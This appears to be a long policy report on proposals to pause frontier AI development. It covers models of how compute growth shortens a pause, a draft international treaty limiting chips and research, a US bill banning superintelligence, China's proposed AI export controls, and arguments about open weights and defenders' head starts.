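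Other critics thought the companies were doing far too little. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" and called on governments to stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems. The Internet Governance Project doubts that governments could do so, arguing that they wouldn't trust each other enough to stop or to allow inspections of their hardware and software, and that nobody could enforce an agreement against a powerful country that broke it.

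Much of this disagreement is about how long it takes to make AI safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

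Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, took a middle position. She considered OpenAI's August halt a good sign and argued that pacing means giving a company enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than waiting for a fixed period. On this view, the standard matters more than the length of the halt, and in 2026 each company set its own standard.

### How growing compute shortens the delay

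A much longer pause could also delay capabilities by less than its length. If a company keeps adding chips while its research is paused, it resumes with more computing power and can recover some of the lost time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the Texas A&M University economist Gan, provides a model for estimating this effect.

In the model, a company's computing power K grows at a steady rate, and the company spends a share x of it on making models more capable. Capability F then rises at the rate

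dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

φ(F) represents how much the company's current models speed up its research, and the exponent ε represents how strongly research speed depends on compute. Gan sets ε at 0.5, so quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. He also assumes that compute doubles every six months, or quadruples in a year, so research capacity, the second term in the formula, doubles each year.

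Reaching each level of capability takes a fixed total of research capacity, added up over time. A pause changes when the company does that research, but not how much it needs. This is true however strongly AI speeds up its own development, because φ depends on the models' capability, not on the date.

Suppose a company stops at the start for p years while its computing power keeps growing, then returns to its usual research share. Let g be the factor by which research capacity grows each year. A milestone that was due after M years now arrives after T years, where

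g^T = g^M + g^p − 1

If a company's research capacity triples each year, a six-month pause delays a milestone due after 12 months by about 2.4 months. The right-hand side is 3 + 1.73 − 1, or 3.73. Three to the power of 1.20 is 3.73, so the milestone arrives after 1.20 years, or 14.4 months.

The delay is short because the company paused during the six months when it had the least capacity. It lost the equivalent of eight months' work at its starting capacity. By month 12 its capacity has tripled and is still growing, so it makes up that work in under three months. The delay is longer if capacity grows more slowly, and shorter for milestones further away.

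| Milestone was due in | Delay if capacity triples yearly | Delay if capacity doubles yearly | Delay with no growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 3.9 months | 4.4 months | 6 months |
| Month 12 | 2.4 months | 3.3 months | 6 months |
| Month 18 | 1.4 months | 2.4 months | 6 months |
| Month 24 | 0.9 months | 1.7 months | 6 months |

By the same formula, stopping all capability research for two weeks would delay a milestone a year away by five to seven days. OpenAI's August halt let smaller training runs continue, so it probably caused a shorter delay.

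A later pause causes more delay. If the company with tripling capacity stopped in months 7 to 12 instead of at the start, the milestone due in month 12 would slip by 3.9 months. But in most of the cases Gan examines, safety research is more valuable when done early, because it protects every later model. Waiting is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and earlier findings lose much of their value.

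If a company catches up after a pause, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by less, but it isn't much safer for the company's lead. Right after a six-month pause, the company is six months late on whatever it was about to achieve, and a rival could overtake it then. Gan therefore measures how much lead a pause uses up by the largest delay at any milestone. Under Amodei's condition, a six-month pause would use six months of the lead even if it delayed a milestone a year away by only 2.4 months.

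### Keeping the delay and using it for safety

A regulator can prevent the catch-up by limiting research after the pause. Gan's main proposal, "learn-then-replay", is designed to do this. For up to a year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development path, with every milestone delayed by the length of the pause. After a year, its computing power has grown enough that this takes only 12.5 percent of it, instead of the usual 50 percent, and the company can use the rest for safety or for customers.

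Gan tests the proposal on a scenario from the AI Futures Project, in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that humans lose control. The regulator promises that the monthly risk will stay below about 1.6 percent for each of three companies and that no milestone will be more than 12 months late. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

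Without safety research, the final model in this scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the company has to halve the danger nearly six times. If it puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole process takes 17.2 months. It has 30 months, so it can keep both promises in principle. But if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, the company can't keep both under any policy. Learn-then-replay needs at least 0.69 times the assumed productivity. At that level, it reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

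These percentages depend on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict safety rules would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, and he says the results illustrate that judgment and are not estimates. Starting from a much lower risk, such as 10 percent, would not change the minimum productivity, because he scales the ceiling down with the risk. He also assumes that the company obeys the rules, and he does not model the rival's behavior.

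The catch-up calculation needs fewer assumptions, but two of them are doubtful. The first is that later research with more chips can fully replace earlier research with fewer. More chips don't speed up some work, because training runs take weeks and researchers need the results of one experiment before they can design the next. A paused company would then recover less time than the table shows. The second is that research stops during a pause. Every company that stopped training in 2026 kept some research going, which would let it recover more time.

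The calculation also assumes that computing power grows just as fast during a pause. This is realistic for a short pause. Anthropic has agreed to spend $35 billion with the computing supplier Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, and a six-week delay won't cancel those contracts. A pause of several years might frighten investors into funding fewer data centers. If governments also stopped the supply of new chips, a six-month pause would delay every later milestone by the full six months.

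## A proposed agreement that limits both computing power and research

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves what to stop and when to start again. An international agreement would take those decisions away from companies. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would halt progress toward superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt would last until people knew how to build such systems safely, which could take decades.

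Because no treaty can recall a published training method, the draft agreement restricts large numbers of chips and research into better methods. Scher and colleagues argue that it has to restrict both, because AI could keep improving through whichever one governments left unrestricted.

The United States and China would lead the coalition. They would form an Executive Council in which each has a veto. A technical body under the council would keep a register of chips and adjust the limits. Scher and colleagues think an American pause on its own might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They also think someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China paused, so they want nearly every other state to join.

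### Limits on training

The rules depend on how many operations a training run uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer submits its code and data in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
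| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ | Forbidden |

Training DeepSeek's base model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is over the proposed limit, so the agreement would prohibit training another like it. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better methods will make future models more capable for the same compute. They call all their numbers best guesses.

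The proposal's separate limit on further training is its most direct response to DeepSeek-R1. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone can download many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from running these models, but think governments can prevent large modifications to them. Reinforcement learning on a downloaded base model would count toward the limit, but giving the model better instructions wouldn't, because that leaves its parameters unchanged.

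### Registering and monitoring the chips

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s and place it under monitoring. Large data centers could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days, and anyone moving chips would have to get approval and give 14 days' notice. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

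Owners could go on running existing models, so inspectors would need to distinguish running models from training them. Chips exchange far more data during training, so slow cables between them can prevent training while still allowing models to run. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still couldn't rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Tamper-resistant controls built into the chips would make inspections less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect these to take two to five years to develop.

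New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory that AI chips need. Old chips are harder to find, partly because smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

A larger cluster could complete a forbidden run sooner, leaving less time to find it. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would need, assuming that the chips use a fast, low-precision number format and work at half their top speed.

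| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Planned date for registering such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The plan would register most clusters at about the time they could first be used to break the ban, but the largest could be used to break it within hours. The plan also allows up to two years to find the smallest clusters, although the treaty text sets a 120-day deadline for all clusters.

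### What an unmonitored cluster could do

A group with 16 H100s would not have to register them and could use the published training method. At the speed the table assumes, it would reach the limit on further training in about 73 days, with no inspector to stop it. Repeating R1-Zero's training on 16 similar chips would take just under nine months.

But 16 H100s have only 1,280 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek's base model occupies 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Storing a correction of the same size for every parameter brings the total to 1,342 gigabytes, and training requires storing other data too. The group would have to adjust only part of the model or choose a smaller one. A model with 32 billion parameters fits easily, and DeepSeek's method began to work at about that size.

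Under the agreement, small groups could therefore still use the public method, but only on base models that they could already download when it took effect. The timing matters because a treaty signed in November 2025 might have prevented the release of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, while one signed now would come too late for both.

### How large a hidden data center could be

A hostile government, however, could hide far more than 16 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing escape from the controls, preventing anyone from acquiring chips outside them, and detecting hidden capacity. They argue that how well governments can do the third determines how small a training run they can control. Their summary, *Is a pause enforceable?*, puts the limit of detection at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody actively conceals the chips,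 and they acknowledge that concealment may raise it.

This is close to the estimate by Scher and colleagues, who think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers of about 10,000 H100-equivalents from their buildings, heat and power supply. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think finding clusters below 100 may be quite difficult. Neither estimate comes from a trial in which one team hid chips and another tried to find them. *How to Catch a GPU* also considers only what is technically possible, not whether governments would allow the searches, and it doesn't cover consumer graphics cards.

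An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 10,000 of them work at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, they perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations

Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which a data center at the limit of detection could perform in 58 days. In 100 days, it would do about ten times as much computing as DeepSeek needed for its base model. With today's public methods, a hidden project could probably train a model far better than GPT-4.

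Overtaking the frontier would take much longer. If a dangerous capability takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as in the earlier example, the same 10,000 chips would need four years. Governments could therefore probably detect such a project in time, at least with current methods. But the same data center would exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under three days. To enforce that limit, governments would have to rely on sales records, undercover purchases, whistleblowers, and interviews with the technicians who build and maintain data centers.

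### Why the draft also restricts research

These calculations change as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in about four years, and 16 chips could train it in a week. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 20 each year, which is Scher's own overall estimate, the same reduction would take about a year and a half. Eventually, governments would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

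They also worry that a single discovery could make the thresholds useless with little warning. By one estimate, the Transformer alone was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

The draft would therefore restrict four kinds of research:

- Training methods that make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to develop
- Methods for training across many small sites or otherwise avoiding the compute thresholds
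- Better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would divide this work into controlled research, which governments monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody may fund, teach or publish. It would not restrict research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, unless that research advances general capabilities.

The list of approved methods would restrict the use of methods that are already public. Governments could leave the algorithm in DeepSeek's paper off the list, and developers then couldn't lawfully use it in any run above 10²² operations, even though the paper would still be available. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in a declared run, they would also have evidence that someone had been doing prohibited research.

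### What governments could not reverse

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett examines how governments could lose the ability to impose such limits. He is also one of the draft's lead authors, so his assessment is not independent. He identifies 15 developments that would make restraint harder and rates how reversible each one is. He thinks governments could still recover if states refused inspections or AI companies gained too much influence, but finding chips that have spread to many untracked owners would be difficult.

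He rates three developments as "almost impossible" to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new AI paradigms, and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could, as is or after someone modifies it, cause a catastrophe directly or greatly help to build another model that could. A harmless base model could therefore count as dangerous if someone could make it harmful with a public training method.

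Barnett also argues that governments can restrict the training of a model much more easily than its use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor even small clusters. Even if a government deleted the model, it couldn't prove to other governments that it had destroyed every copy. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and developers make many copies during ordinary training.

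He finds no clear sign by which governments could tell that they were about to reach a point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model is capable enough to start building dangerous successors. He therefore recommends that governments prepare now, for example by requiring new chips to report their location, encouraging small buyers to rent chips instead of owning them, and keeping chip manufacturing concentrated.

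The lack of a warning sign is a good argument for these preparations, because they cost little and leave the decision about a halt open. It is a less persuasive argument for halting now, because if nobody can tell where the danger begins, a government might give up years of useful AI while the danger was still far off. Scher and colleagues accept that loss because they think a 10 percent chance of human extinction is already far too high. A government that puts the risk much lower has less reason to accept it.

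### Whether a ban on research could work

Research restrictions are the weakest part of the proposal, because inspectors can't track ideas the way they can count chips. The restrictions also limit speech. Scher and colleagues call them "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep the compute limits working. They point to several earlier attempts to control dangerous knowledge.

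The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech. It might have done so in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A democracy can therefore pass such a law, but the law can do little once the information is public.

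Until 1996, the United States also controlled exports of encryption as if it were a weapon, but the encryption program PGP had been spreading abroad over the internet since 1991. Encryption was harder to contain than nuclear weapons because anyone with an ordinary computer could use it, while a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. AI training is somewhere between the two. A leaked method for training frontier models has limited use for someone without thousands of chips, but it becomes more useful as the number of chips needed falls.

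Scher and colleagues reply that the ban doesn't have to be perfect. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so governments could achieve a lot by stopping publication and funding. Scientists sometimes accept limits voluntarily, as biologists did at the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering in 1975. Governments could also pay AI researchers to do other work. An international center founded in 1994 did this for former Soviet nuclear scientists, so that they wouldn't sell their skills.

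Deciding what to ban would still be hard. A chemist who finds a cheaper way to train a model for drug discovery may have found a cheaper way to train any model. The technical body would have to judge each case separately, often before anyone knew how widely the method applied. Strict rulings would block useful science, while lenient ones could let forbidden work continue under another name.

Critics also worry that a government could abuse its power to question and track researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the current course is worse, because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligent system. This reply will convince only those who expect superintelligence fairly soon and think its makers might be able to control it.

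### Secret programs and AI researchers

A state could sign the agreement and continue the research in secret. Scher and colleagues think it would struggle to find the staff without anyone noticing. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical employees. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the money and computing power to develop a frontier model. Other countries could notice if such people changed jobs or disappeared from public work. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which might encourage some people in a secret program to report it.

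These measures are more likely to uncover a large program than a small one. Scher and colleagues concede that work on an alternative kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Barnett adds that a state that won't let inspectors into its military data centers may also refuse to show them its classified research. Even if that state has no secret program, its rivals can't confirm this, and their suspicion could lead them to start their own.

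The draft's inspection rules don't solve this. A surprise inspection needs the agreement of everyone on the Executive Council, which at first means the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its spies and satellites. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties despite deep distrust. But those inspectors counted missiles, which are much easier to find than a small group working on an algorithm.

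AI systems that can do research themselves would undermine the restrictions more seriously. A government could then run a secret program while recruiting very few scientists, and interviews with human researchers would reveal little. The draft lets people run existing models because in August 2025 those models didn't seem capable of contributing much to superintelligence research. That assumption is already weaker, since Anthropic's newest models help the company with research on later models.

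Scher and colleagues respond that development should stop before anyone trains a model that can substantially automate AI research. If such a model already exists, governments would also have to control its use, which Scher and colleagues consider much more invasive. Negotiators drafting a treaty now would therefore have to decide whether companies could keep using their newest models freely, a question the 2025 draft could largely leave out.

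### Enforcement and breakout time

If a country broke the agreement, the others would normally start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. They could also do this to countries that had never signed. Scher and colleagues include these powers because they think a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. But a government that considers the danger exaggerated would see such an attack as an act of war, and attacking the United States or China could start a nuclear war.

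A country could leave the agreement by giving 12 months' notice and surrendering or disabling its monitored chips. A government that planned to race ahead probably wouldn't wait that long. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued building weapons despite sanctions.

A country's breakout time is how long it needs to reach a forbidden capability after deciding to break the rules. Under the draft agreement, it could be very short because the data centers would remain in place. A country with a million H100-equivalents could perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this concern. If governments dismantled all AI chips and the factories that make them, breakout might take a decade or more, but the world would also lose the benefits of running existing models. The two main powers could instead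 install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or use chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licenses.

A proposal from September 2026 would base a pause on breakout time, which is how long a team would need to reach dangerous capabilities. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. Governments would limit models and chips so that even a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years. They would then still have about a year to respond if that estimate were badly wrong. The stronger the models they allowed, the fewer chips they could permit.

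This approach deals with public methods more directly than a fixed threshold does. If someone published a better training method, the breakout time would shorten, possibly by a lot, and governments would lower the limits to restore it. Suppose again that a dangerous model takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations with today's methods and that a hidden project has 10,000 H100s. The project can start training at once or wait for better methods.

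| Yearly fall in compute needed | Best time to start | Training time | Total breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | Immediately | 48 months | 48 months |
| 3 times | After 16 months | 11 months | 27 months |
| 20 times | After 10 months | 4 months | 14 months |

If methods stopped improving, this project would not succeed within the two-to-three-year target. If they improved 20-fold a year, it would succeed in little more than one year. A successful research ban would therefore delay the project by 21 to 34 months. The example leaves out failed runs and the experiments a project would need, so the real times would probably be longer.

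Nuclear inspectors have an easier job than AI inspectors would, because they know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs and can measure how much a country has. Nobody can measure how far a model is from a dangerous capability, and each improvement in AI may speed up the next. The proposal also suggests destroying the weights of the strongest existing models, including GPT-6 and Fable 5.1, but governments would have no reliable way to confirm that the companies had done so. Destroying them also wouldn't set anyone back further than the best models already available for download.

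### The Sanders and Casar bill

No government has adopted anything like the draft treaty, but two American lawmakers have proposed part of it as national law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. It would also direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

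Under the bill described in Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, a company would need a federal charter to build advanced AI, and regulators would have full access to its employees, buildings and AI systems. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could lose its charter and have to hand over its technology to be destroyed. Casar said the bill would also ban "AI building AI". That would address the problem of AI systems doing AI research within the United States, though officials would have to decide how much help from a model is too much.

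According to its summary, Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also covers systems that someone "can easily" modify to reach the forbidden level of ability. A company therefore couldn't escape the ban by releasing a powerful base model and leaving users to do the final training with public methods.

But the sponsors describe that level inconsistently. The summary covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", while their announcement refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A prosecutor could argue that some existing models already meet the first description, but it would be much harder to argue that they meet the second.

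Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely right or extremely wrong. But the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The day before the bill was introduced, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports.

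The bill's pause could also be far shorter than the one Scher and colleagues want. It would end once the new department was running and had set up rules and a review process, even if nobody had yet learned how to make superintelligence safe. Companies could then resume work on advanced models short of superintelligence, but would need federal approval to release them.

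## Alternatives to a pause

Instead of a pause of the kind Sanders and Casar propose, many people would let the leading companies keep training and either control who gets the results or prepare for the harm. They accept different parts of the four-step argument against a pause: the training method is public, outsiders can get the other ingredients, together these are enough to produce dangerous capabilities, and so a pause by the leading companies doesn't stop the danger.

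### Publishing and releasing less

People who want developers to publish less accept the first step only for methods already in print. They want to keep the second step from becoming true for the next generation of models.

The leading companies already keep most of their methods secret. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods spread mainly when employees change jobs or another group has the same idea. Secrecy requires no law or agreement from a foreign government, but it may not last long. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 gave it a lead of only about four months. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to estimate how efficiently a company uses its chips, which a regulator would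 want to know before setting a compute threshold.

Keeping a model's weights private does more, because the developer can still police how people use the model. But most of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese, so an American limit on open weights would achieve little unless China adopted one too.

### China's proposed export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports (Akin, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*, 2026). The ministries took comments until November 15, and the plan was still a proposal on December 3 (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*, 2026). However, its requirement that companies register exports of the listed technologies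 in advance took effect immediately.

A company would need a license to export the weights, source code or other core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures of capability.

China's draft catalogue of export-controlled technologies would ban the export of AI that writes malicious code and evades detection, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defense or core government systems. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints the commerce ministry's explanation that non-state groups or other malicious organizations might get hold of such tools.

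The controls have large exceptions. They don't cover anything already public, whether as open-source software or in an academic paper, so DeepSeek's training method is exempt. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model over the internet. Companies that want to publish a restricted model's weights could get an automatic license, which the ministry says would come almost as soon as they applied.

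The three tests also miss much of what matters for safety. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Only four Chinese models had passed 2 trillion parameters, and one of them, Kimi K3, is already public, which makes it exempt. Z.ai's models are all smaller, so GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, would have needed a license only if it ranked in a top ten or met one of the separate tests for hacking tools. Companies could also design future models to stay just under the parameter limit, and the exemption for public technology gives them a reason to rush releases out before the rules become final.

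Early signs suggest that Beijing doesn't intend to end open releases. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) cites a state-media account that both companies completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing within a week. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that MiniMax said its registration included some unreleased models. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether automatic licensing will be just paperwork or a new way to control open models. It could easily start as paperwork and become a means of control, because a government that registers every release knows where to intervene. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, likewise thinks Beijing is showing that it could cut off the supply of open models.

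Companies have already gone further than the draft requires. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their latest models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The month before, the security company CrowdStrike had said that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries.

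Withholding weights is a stronger measure than removing attack material from training. A model that no longer hacks well but still programs well is a good starting point for an attacker to train further with the public method. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing attack material balances cost and effectiveness well but can't eliminate the risk.

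### The case for openness

Many countries have no company that can train a frontier model, so they build on someone else's. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives several examples. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it launched in March 2026, turned out to be built on DeepSeek-V3, although the Japanese government partly funded it. Singapore's main national model is built on Alibaba's Qwen. If Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, these countries would have to use older models or rent access to foreign ones on terms the owner could change.

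Open weights also let independent researchers examine a model directly, and Hugging Face used open-weight AI to help investigate its break-in when American models refused to help. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that limits on developing and spreading AI block good uses along with harmful ones, and become less feasible as more developers appear.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* objects to the effort enforcement would require. Controlling nuclear weapons took an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for training new base models, but not for copying a file.

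These are good arguments against a permanent ban, but weaker ones against a delay. If a base model is released six months late, a Japanese company still gets it, and other people may have used the time to prepare for attackers who get it too.

### Who reaches a capability first

Supporters of the second alternative accept the first three steps, at least in the long run. They expect dangerous capabilities to spread and want defenders to have them first.

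Pilz and colleagues define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for each dollar spent on training. It rises as chips get cheaper and training methods improve. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

As training becomes more efficient, more people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone gets better performance for the same money, including the companies that spend most (the performance effect). New capabilities, including dangerous ones, therefore tend to appear first at those companies and reach others later.

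Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train today, and the cost falls by a factor of three each year. A company with $100 million could afford it after 2.1 years, and a group with $1 million could afford it after 6.3 years. By then, $1 billion would also buy the leading developer 1,000 times as much effective training compute as it does today. If the cost fell 20-fold each year, the company would wait about nine months and the group 2.3 years.

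These waits assume that everyone trains their own model, and a group that can download one waits only for someone to release it. Pilz and colleagues discuss several other exceptions:

- Some tasks have a performance ceiling, near which further efficiency barely helps the leaders and smaller developers catch up. Persuasion may be one, since a year of frontier progress seems to have added little.
- Some dangerous capabilities may first appear in specialized models. The protein-structure program AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed.
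- A developer may fail to notice a capability before releasing the model, in which case defenders get no warning.
- In some fields, a better model may not be enough for defense. A very good protein model might still not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but the attackers can't yet do it.

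Toner argues against plans to keep misusable AI out of the wrong hands indefinitely. She compares them to controlling uranium in a world where a nuclear weapon needs less of it every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. She thinks similar controls on AI would become more invasive and less effective every year.

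She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers and governments can postpone wide availability, for example by delaying open releases. They can also predict a capability earlier, for example by running trials that measure how much a model helps beginners.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the clearest example of staged access, in which a developer gives a model to selected defenders before anyone else. Anthropic was withholding the model by February 2026, selected defenders had it from April, and GLM-5.3 became downloadable in August. Mythos Preview's lead over downloadable models in writing exploits therefore lasted about six months, and defenders had access for about four of them. Its lead in carrying out long attacks lasted longer.

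The value of those four months depended on how fast organizations installed fixes. Suppose half of the machines still vulnerable to a flaw get the fix each month. After four months, about 6 percent remain vulnerable. If it takes six months to fix each half, 63 percent remain vulnerable after four months. The same head start can therefore help a bank with a good security team a great deal but a small hospital very little.

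The buffer may also end before the next open base model comes out, which could catch defenders off guard. Toner worries that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Reasoning training was such a technique, as GLM-5.3 showed.

### Whether a pause gives defenders more time

A pause can lengthen or shorten the buffer, depending on when it starts. For a rough comparison using the Institute for Progress estimates cited earlier, suppose American companies would reach a dangerous capability in month 12. Chinese companies would publish a model with that capability 6.5 months later, or 13 months later without any American help.

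| What American companies do | When they have the capability | When anyone can download it | How long defenders have it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue and release as usual | Month 12 | Month 18.5 | Up to 6.5 months |
| Stop training now | Not during the pause | Month 18.5 to 25 | No time |
| Continue to month 12, then give the model only to defenders | Month 12 | Month 18.5 to 25 | 6.5 to 13 months |

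The third option would probably end up near the low end of its range, because Chinese companies could learn from everything released up to month 12. It also assumes that nobody steals the model.

If American companies stop now, defenders lose their head start. As the Astra example showed, this is a serious loss in cybersecurity. It is a much smaller loss in biology, because a government can stockpile masks or speed up vaccine production without a better AI model. A pause by American companies alone is therefore more useful for biological defense than for cyber defense. A pause that also bound Chinese companies would still leave defenders without a better model, but it would postpone the attackers' version for as long as it lasted.

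### Guarding the points where harm occurs

Even if all four steps hold, much of the harm could still be prevented, because an attacker needs vulnerable software, biological materials or an audience as well as a dangerous model. Bernardi and colleagues call for this kind of adaptation, which they define as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread.

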